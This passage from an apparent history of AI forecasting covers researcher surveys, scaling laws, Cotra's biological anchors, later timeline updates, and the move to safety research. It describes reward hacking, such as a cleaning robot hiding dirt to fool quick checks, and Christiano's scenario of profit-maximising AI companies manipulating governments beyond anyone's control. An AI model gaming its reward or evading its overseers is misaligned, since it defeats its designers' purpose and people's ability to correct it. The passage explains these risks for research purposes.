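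Each person gave three points on a timeline. The team fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each set of points, giving that person's probability of HLMI within *t* years, and then averaged the curves of all *n* people:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The average probability of HLMI reached 10 per cent after nine years, in 2025, and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. A confident minority can strongly affect the early part of such a curve. If one researcher in five is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and everyone else gives it no chance of arriving that soon, the average is 20 per cent. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

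Respondents also disagreed widely around the average. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave even odds of HLMI within 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America within 74. That 44-year gap is about as wide as the one between Yudkowsky and Shulman in 2013. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Many of the Asian graduates were by then studying or working elsewhere, so they read the same papers and attended the same conferences as their colleagues. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a person's date. It is hard to see why the country of a first degree should matter so much more than experience if the dates came mainly from technical knowledge. The headline figure of 2061 also depends on how many people from each region replied.

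Most of these researchers (67 per cent) said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while 10 per cent said the opposite. The median career was six years long, so the second half had typically begun around 2013, early in the deep learning surge. They saw progress accelerating but, on average, still put HLMI decades away. Even with those long timelines, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less.

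### Tasks and occupations

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked a smaller, randomly chosen group when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this after about 120 years, compared with 45 years among those asked about every task. The forecasts for a 10 per cent chance were closer, at 20 years and nine years.

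The forecast date for automating every occupation should be no later than the date for automating every task. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as reading scans, operating and talking to patients. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the surgeon's job and every other job. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But because respondents were allocated at random, it is very unlikely that the two groups really held views some 75 years apart.

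The gap between the occupations and tasks forecasts was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. In the occupations version, respondents first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing that hardest case may have led them to give a later date for the automation of all occupations. The other difference is that only respondents to the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

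A subtler change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within set numbers of years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first version produced a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years and the second within 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found an effect in the same direction.

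A person with a settled timeline would give much the same answer to each version of the question. Many of these researchers probably made up their numbers as they answered, as Karnofsky suspected when he gave surveys little weight in 2016, so 2061 is a poor guide to the field's considered opinion. Their answers can still show change over time if the questions stay the same, because the same distortions then affect every round.

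The polls Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 are a poor starting point for measuring a trend, because their methods differed from those of the 2016 survey. They asked about most professions instead of every task, used only the version of the question that produces earlier dates, and drew many of their replies from AGI enthusiasts. Each difference would make their median date, 2040, earlier. The 2016 survey's date was 2061, but the two figures can't show whether researchers grew more or less sceptical during the years of AlexNet and AlphaGo, or whether their views changed at all.

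### When the medians fell

Two smaller surveys followed. In early 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh questioned 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers, and 548 readers of an online article about a poker program that had beaten top players. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes the method. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the project has kept up to date, gives the median forecasts as 2061 for the AI authors, 2065 for the roboticists, and 2039 for the readers.

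Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The median forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent thus doubled the wait, which shows that forecasts can depend heavily on whether a definition requires "most" tasks or "all" of them. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were less uncertain about them.

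The best evidence for the period before 2020 comes from a survey in autumn 2019, part of which the organisers resent in March 2020 after a technical error. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used, and analysed 296 forecasts. The median date for HLMI was 2060. For comparison, they recalculated the 2016 result with their own method, which takes the median of the respondents' curve parameters instead of averaging the probabilities, and got 2058. The two-year difference was not statistically significant. Their definition of HLMI was also easier to meet, requiring only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, so if anything it should have produced an earlier date.

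They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them with their old answers. These people were given the original definition again. Their combined median moved from 2062 to 2076, the opposite of what we would expect if deep learning was shortening researchers' timelines. With so few people, the change could be chance, and the panel could also have missed a real shift of several years in either direction.

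Researchers did come to expect some narrower achievements sooner, though this need not mean they expected machines to do everything sooner. Respondents in 2019 expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while those in 2016 had expected it by 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the change. The original paper on the 2016 survey gave 2049, presumably because it combined the answers differently, so the difference in method may account for ten of the 25 years.

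The table shows the four large surveys. The 2019 results did not include the occupations question, and that year's 10 per cent date is not comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues used a method that gives less weight to a confident minority.

| Survey | Response rate | 10% date, HLMI | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
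| 2019 | 20% | 2039 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI median moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The 13-year shift was a real change of opinion. The 2023 survey took place in October, after ChatGPT had made language models familiar to the public. It reached 2,778 people instead of 738 and drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. Even the question wording that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

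In the 2023 survey, a large sample of researchers also answered a version of Hanson's question, estimating how much of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they joined it. If progress continued at those rates, the median remaining time would be 19 years, whereas most of the answers Hanson collected implied two centuries or more.

### The researchers and the risk community

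In 2016 the two groups' forecasts were closer than their reputations suggest. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036. A few weeks later, machine-learning researchers responding to a survey gave a more demanding event, on average, a 10 per cent chance by 2025. A confident minority may account for much of that early average, but Karnofsky's minimum would not have seemed rash compared with the survey results.

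The groups differ more in how their views changed. MIRI's staff raised their probability of AGI before 2035 between about 2015 and early 2017, and many forum forecasts shifted to earlier dates in 2020, while the researchers' median stayed near 2060 throughout. The survey series starts after AlphaGo's victory, so it cannot show whether the match had already changed researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts lists no survey between 2019 and 2022, so researchers' first reaction to the language models of 2020 is also missing, although it had no visible effect on the median two years later.

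The samples also differ. The risk community's dates come from people who chose to publish them, while the surveys are weakened by nonresponse, since about four in five researchers did not reply. Grace defends the later rounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that a response rate of around 10 per cent is normal for a mailing that large. People with first degrees from Asia replied less often than average that year and expected HLMI sooner, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. That bias is small compared with the framing effects, and it cannot explain why the median did not change for six years.

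The gap had widened greatly by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that in April and May of that year a panel of experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, their median date for it was 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century puts the unconditional median at roughly 2057. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. The two forecasts concern different events, but the definitions can hardly account for a thirty-year difference.

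Recent results favour the earlier dates. The same panel's median expert had predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one edition of the test soon after that survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters had. The earlier surveys' steady estimate of 2060 is therefore weak evidence that the risk community brought its dates forward too soon.

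## Language-model scaling and the forecasts of 2020

While the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers stayed near 2060, OpenAI was finding that language models improved predictably when trained with more compute. This gave forecasters a new way to estimate when advanced AI might arrive, by asking how much compute it would need and when someone could afford to buy that much.

### Predicting the next word

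A language model takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself contains the right answers. If a passage reads "48 plus 76 is 124", for example, the right answer after "is" would be 124. Training otherwise works as it does for image networks, with the same logarithmic measure of error. The model's loss is its average error, usually over text it has not seen before. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats.

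A language model can predict some tokens from grammar alone, but others depend on facts, arithmetic or what a character did ten paragraphs earlier, so it can keep lowering its loss by learning about whatever people write about. AlphaGo Zero needed an exact score and a perfect simulator of its game, whereas a language model can be scored automatically on text about almost any subject. But that score rewards the model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

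### From AlexNet to GPT-2

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which estimated the compute used in the largest training runs since AlexNet. The amount had doubled about every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given roughly a sevenfold increase.

Most of the growth therefore came from laboratories using more chips for longer, and budgets could not keep rising that fast. Even if a dollar bought 40 per cent more compute each year, the 2018 trend would raise the cost of a training run from $1 million to more than $30 billion within five years. The estimate also covered only the inputs to training, so forecasters could not use it alone to predict what the extra compute would achieve.

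OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. GPT-2 could continue a news story in plausible prose, and OpenAI withheld the full model for about nine months because it feared misuse. The model could also answer a few questions and translate a little, although nobody had trained it for either task. It did both poorly, and it was unclear whether a larger model would do better.

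### A law for the loss

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss changed as they varied the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. Their models ranged from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. The proportions of a network hardly mattered. One comparison varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. Scale mattered much more. For compute *C*, spent as efficiently as possible, they found

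*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

where *L* is the loss and *C*₀ is about 3.1 × 10^8. The unit of compute is a petaflop/s-day, or 10^15 operations a second for a day.

The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with one unit of compute and 2.37 with ten. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The first such increase raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) from 7.0 to 9.4 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

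The returns from scaling diminished steeply, but a laboratory could now estimate the benefit of a large training run before paying for it. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much data. DeepMind researchers revised this recommendation in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

The law could not hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Two of the fitted formulas also conflicted at very large scale, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the amount of text involved. The two predictions crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion weights, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Kaplan and colleagues thought this point was many orders of magnitude away,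 but OpenAI came within a factor of three of the compute figure a few months later.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model's design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3,600 petaflop/s-days, assuming six operations per weight per token. Its loss departed only slightly, if at all, from the trend in smaller models.

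To test GPT-3, the researchers usually wrote between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into the prompt and left the last one unfinished for the model to complete. In this method, called few-shot learning, the model uses the examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Earlier language models had usually needed thousands of labelled examples and a separate round of training for each task. The table compares some of GPT-3's few-shot scores with other results of the time.

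| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, best specially trained system |
| Questions people typed into a search engine (Natural Questions) | 29.9% | 44.5%, best specially trained system |
| Mixed language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0, best specially trained system |
| Multiple-choice analogies from a college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
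| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |

GPT-2 had scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions. GPT-3 got 88.6 per cent on the original set of Winograd schemas, the ambiguous-pronoun puzzles that one of Yudkowsky's panellists had thought AI could not solve within two years. That score calls for some caution because 132 of the schemas were in the training text, and GPT-3 scored 2.6 per cent lower on examples without a detected overlap.

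*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes few-shot learning as mostly absent from GPT-2. More of the same training had made few-shot learning useful, which suggested that at least some abilities would not need separate inventions. In 2016, Karnofsky had identified the number of inventions required as a central uncertainty.

But the scaling law had predicted only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth average can hide large changes in ability, much as steady economic growth can hide the technologies behind it. For example, the second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition right about half the time and most other sums less than 10 per cent of the time. The full model got 100 per cent on two-digit addition, 80 per cent on three-digit addition and about 25 per cent on four-digit addition. Memorisation explains little of this, since a search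 of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

The underlying improvement may have been more gradual than the jump suggests. The full model was 13 times larger than the next largest one tested, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right 12.5 per cent of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get 73 per cent of answers right. Other abilities hardly changed with size, and none of the models could reliably reverse the letters of a word.

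So a forecaster could use the law to estimate the loss of a model trained with 100 times the compute, but not to predict whether that model could run a business or do research. Brown and colleagues expected pure text prediction to run into limits, and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and training on human preferences.

### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap with estimates based on the brain. She shared her work in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, calling the numbers "very much in flux" and asking readers not to circulate the graphs. She assumed that developers could train a transformative model if they had enough compute, and estimated when they would have it.

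In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) began by estimating the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many because human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones. Training a model takes much more compute than running it, so she compared several ways of estimating the training compute.

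| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Median operations for training |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^15 a second for a billion seconds, times 1,000 for less efficient learning | 10^27 |
| A brain-sized neural network | 10^16 a second, times the experience that current networks of that size would need | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10^25 a second in all animal brains, for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

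The range for neural networks is so wide because Cotra did not know how long a model would have to act before it got feedback on its performance. She called this period the horizon. In text prediction, feedback comes with every token. At 10^16 operations a second, a model could process 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 30 million years, with 10^31 operations. If each round of feedback took a year instead of a second, the same number of rounds would require about 30 million times as much computation. Short horizons might be enough to automate customer service or routine programming. But she thought a transformative model might need abilities, such as learning new skills quickly, that evolution had selected for over whole lifetimes.

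She gave most weight to the neural-network estimates and little to the one based on a human lifetime. GPT-3 had already read as much as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had trained for 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was transformative. If the lifetime estimate were right, a company could probably have built transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and someone would already have tried. Another estimate set the number of weights equal to the size of the human genome. According to a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, she left a 10 per cent chance that all the estimates were far too low.

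The rest of the calculation covered costs and spending. She expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to reduce the compute required, though more slowly than they had in image recognition. She guessed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this figure would then double every two years until it reached about 1 per cent of American economic output.

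The lowest neural-network estimate, 10^31 operations, shows how these parts combine. At the prices Cotra used, that much computation would have cost about $80 trillion in 2020, close to world output. Fifteen years of falling hardware prices would divide the cost by 64. If algorithms also became 30 per cent more efficient each year, it would fall by another factor of 51, to about $25 billion. The largest budget in 2035 would be $32 billion, so a developer could just afford it. A model that needed 10^38 operations would cost ten million times as much, which no developer could afford.

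Repeating this for every estimate and averaging the results gave a probability of transformative AI by each year. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the probabilities as 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Cotra's median was earlier than the survey medians of the time, but it was a new estimate and does not show that she had changed her mind. It was also close to the 2060 that Karnofsky gave a year later. Her main contribution was to separate the assumptions, so that a critic could replace one number and see how much the date changed. One assumption was that training a large neural network would eventually be enough, and someone who doubted this had little reason to accept the date.

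A forecasting tournament in 2022 shows how much depended on that assumption. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it used superforecasters' own estimates of prices and spending. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75 per cent. Their views on costs can hardly explain a difference that large, so most of them must have rejected some other part of the model.

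### The scaling hypothesis and the forum forecasts

In May 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued more directly from GPT-3 in his essay "The Scaling Hypothesis". He proposed that once researchers have a simple design that works at any size, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with the task. A text predictor first learns spelling and common phrases, which account for most of the early fall in the loss. The remaining errors come from passages where it has to keep track of facts, follow an argument or guess what someone believes. Such passages are a small share of all text, so a tiny improvement in the average loss could reflect a large gain in reasoning.

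This explained why a law with such a small exponent might still lead to general intelligence, and GPT-3's arithmetic fitted the explanation well. But the explanation did not establish how low the loss had to fall. Cotra's horizons addressed the same uncertainty in terms of task length, because a model could become excellent at predicting text and still be poor at year-long projects. Branwen was more confident than Cotra that the existing approach would work, but his essay was mainly about the route to AGI, and he did not give year-by-year probabilities.

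Some people revised their forecasts in the summer of 2020. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher at Google, had estimated in 2015 that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. In August 2020 he moved the 10 per cent date ten years earlier, to 2035, and the 50 per cent date five years earlier, to 2045. He left his 90 per cent date at 2070.

LessWrong users then began using a shared thread to post their own probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. By 1 September, a mixture of these forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of 20 June 2047. This is the closest equivalent to a poll of the risk community in 2020, but the participants had volunteered, and popular answers counted for more. Without an earlier round for comparison, it can't be used to measure how far the group's timelines had shifted.

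Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, gave a 25 per cent chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing methods. He got this by multiplying a 3/4 chance of a language model with human-level ability, a 2/3 chance of adding vision and a 1/2 chance of adding the ability to act. If all three worked, his median date was 2029. Otherwise, he thought AGI would need several breakthroughs, and he spread the probability of its arrival evenly over the century, with a 15 per cent chance that it would come after 2100.

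Together these figures put his median in the early 2050s. If new results had persuaded him that existing methods had a 50 per cent chance, his median would have moved to the mid-2030s, even with every other date unchanged. His timeline therefore depended heavily on the kind of AI he expected.

Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned similarly but gave existing methods a 30 per cent chance, with a median of late 2034. He thought that if five more orders of magnitude of compute were enough, AGI would probably come within about five years. Ben Pace replied that large projects run late, and that even the right approach might take a lot of coordination and engineering. A year later Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he had become less confident that AGI would arrive before 2025, partly because laboratories would need new chip factories as well as money.

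Another participant mostly ignored GPT-3. Organised AI research had gone 64 years without reaching AGI since it began in 1956, so he gave it an even chance of going another 64, which put his median at 2084. Fallenstein and Mennen had reasoned similarly in 2013.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He compared it to predicting that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain runs on about 20 watts. In his view, the compute needed for AGI depends on what its designers know, and a new idea can reduce it enormously. He expected such ideas to arrive before anyone built a brain-sized network by brute force,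 so he thought Cotra's median was too late. He had calculated a date from hardware trends himself in 1996, and that date had just passed without AGI.

Yudkowsky's historical example of a failed forecast came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared computers with the brain in the 1980s. In the comments, Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers on the report, called that reading uncharitable. Moravec had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer would by 2030, and he had allowed time for software to catch up. His book *Mind Children* put human equivalence about 40 years ahead, in 2028. That forecast had not failed in 2021, and it now looks rather good.

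Shulman defended the attention to hardware. Progress in AI depends on compute, researchers' work and time, but over the field's history compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More compute also helps people find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments. In 2013 he had expected the hardware boom to slow, which was a main reason his median was about 2080. In 2021 he still thought hardware was the most important input, but by then deep learning had made it possible to get results by spending far more on compute.

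The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that a steady number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas, and she doubted that any amount of compute would let older methods match AlphaGo or GPT-3. Christiano's figures for chess partly support both sides. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have reduced the cost by much more than a thousandfold. But software matters more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because extra hardware hardly helps the old programs at that level.

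Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made, since her report did not claim that developers would build AI by imitating the brain or evolution. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines. He reasoned that if a crude, compute-heavy approach would probably work by some date, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward.

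This answers the complaint about new ideas well, and it makes the two positions more compatible than they sounded. But it holds only if the crude approach would work. It also does little to show how much earlier than 2052 AGI might come, which was the question that mattered most to Yudkowsky.

### How the forecasts changed

Cotra shortened her timeline in August 2022, moving her median for transformative AI to 2040. She now thought that automating AI research, an easier target than automating most jobs, might be enough to set off the larger changes. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale without hitting an obvious barrier. The table lists the main forecasts, which predict different events.

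| Forecast | Made in | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 2020 | AGI | 2045 (was 2050) |
| LessWrong thread, weighted | 2020 | Human-level AGI | June 2047 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Kokotajlo | 2020 | Human-level AGI | Late 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Human-level AGI | 2030 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |

By 2026 there was enough data to check the parts of Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that she was largely right about how progress would happen, since companies built enormous data centres and more compute produced better models. She was also fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed would make training 1.3 times more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about three times.

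Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet. By 2019, researchers could do so with 44 times fewer operations than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could test improvements on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the simple gains. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

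With the smaller errors added in, effective compute (compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate but under 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the model's forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

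This result supports Cotra's method more than her date of 2052. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that the date was too late. He had argued that AGI would come sooner, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. Deep learning did succeed quickly, and the replacement he thought likely has not appeared. His general warning about biological estimates therefore looks weaker than his objection to the date.

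Later forecasters had less need to compare AI with the brain, because they could measure what AI systems did. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, began by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that models could complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI sped up their programmers. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) recorded that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

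In the project's November update, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

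Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months up to October 2026, despite the financial motive to predict early dates that Taylor had pointed out. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

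## The move to safety research on machine-learning systems

In 2013 a typical AI safety project was a MIRI workshop on mathematical logic. By 2020 OpenAI was paying people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and using their choices to train language models, partly as practice for controlling far more capable systems. Timelines shortened over the same years, but the researchers who led the move to experiments seldom gave an earlier expected date for AGI as their main reason.

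### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

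The first problem is negative side effects. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase whenever that is quicker. Its designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but an office contains too many other things to damage. They could instead penalise every change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from moving things. They could avoid this by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying something heavy.

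Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded when it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer notices that thorough cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

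Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good supervision takes a lot of time or effort. Ideally, someone would spend hours inspecting the office after each of the cleaning robot's attempts, but training takes far too many attempts for that. The robot has to learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, so it would be rewarded for hiding the dirt under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful evaluations with many quick checks, so that the robot could learn when the quick checks are reliable.

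The last two problems arise during learning. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift means that the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was trained. A robot that learnt its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets. Learning systems are often confident when they make such mistakes, as some of the authors had seen in their own work on speech recognition.

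MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had already studied some of these problems, but as Amodei and colleagues noted, MIRI had worked at a more philosophical level and paid little attention to modern machine learning. The paper's main novelty was proposing, for each problem, experiments that researchers could run immediately. To study side effects, for example, they could train a program to push a block through a simulated room full of vases, move the vases before every attempt, and test whether it learnt to avoid them without being told to. To study oversight, they could hide the reward on nine attempts out of ten and measure how much more slowly the program learnt.

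"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" bases its case on three trends in AI: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. More things can break in a complicated environment, and only a fairly sophisticated agent can find a dangerous way to cheat. A program that runs a factory can also do more harm than one that gives advice. Amodei and colleagues cited recent progress in vision, Atari games and Go, so the deep learning surge mattered to their case as evidence of what kind of systems people were building. Their argument does not depend on short timelines. They gave no date for AGI and no probability that it would come soon, and their concerns would apply to a warehouse robot in 2025 even if AGI were a century away.

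"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave no dates for AGI, though some of its authors may still have expected it fairly soon. Three of them, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, were the friends whose views informed the estimate for transformative AI that Karnofsky had published a month earlier. Whatever they believed, they had good reason to leave dates out. Critics had called the public debate about superintelligence speculative, and the paper's authors agreed that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Without dates, machine-learning researchers who thought AGI was distant could accept every argument in the paper and start work.

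### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that "prosaic" AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. He called an AGI prosaic if its developers could build it without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, for example by using known forms of reinforcement learning with far more computing power.

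His first premise was that prosaic AGI was likely enough to prepare for, and he put the chance above 10 per cent. He wrote that one lesson of the previous thirty years was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation could do surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think.

Second, he argued that nobody would know how to align it. Developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can calculate. It is easy to calculate a company's profit but hard to calculate everything its shareholders want. Christiano imagined AI systems running autonomous companies to maximize profit. These companies might make cheaper goods, but they might also manipulate governments, and eventually neither their owners nor the police could stop them. Developers could agree to keep their systems weak enough to control,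 but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

Third, Christiano thought that waiting for the machine to exist would not help much. He was answering doubts like those of Legg, who had said that researchers could hardly make AGI safe before they knew how it would work. Christiano replied that if AGI is prosaic, researchers already know roughly how it will work. In his view, they were held back by the lack of any plausible approach to alignment, not by missing details such as the exact shape of the network.

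He also put a limit on how much such details could matter. If AGI could have any of four equally likely designs, each needing a completely different alignment method, a team that prepares for one design has a 25 per cent chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would raise this to 100 per cent, making the team at most four times as productive. More generally, productivity rises by at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

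Christiano's fourth premise was that much of the work would still be useful even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, because its developers would probably use many of the same techniques.

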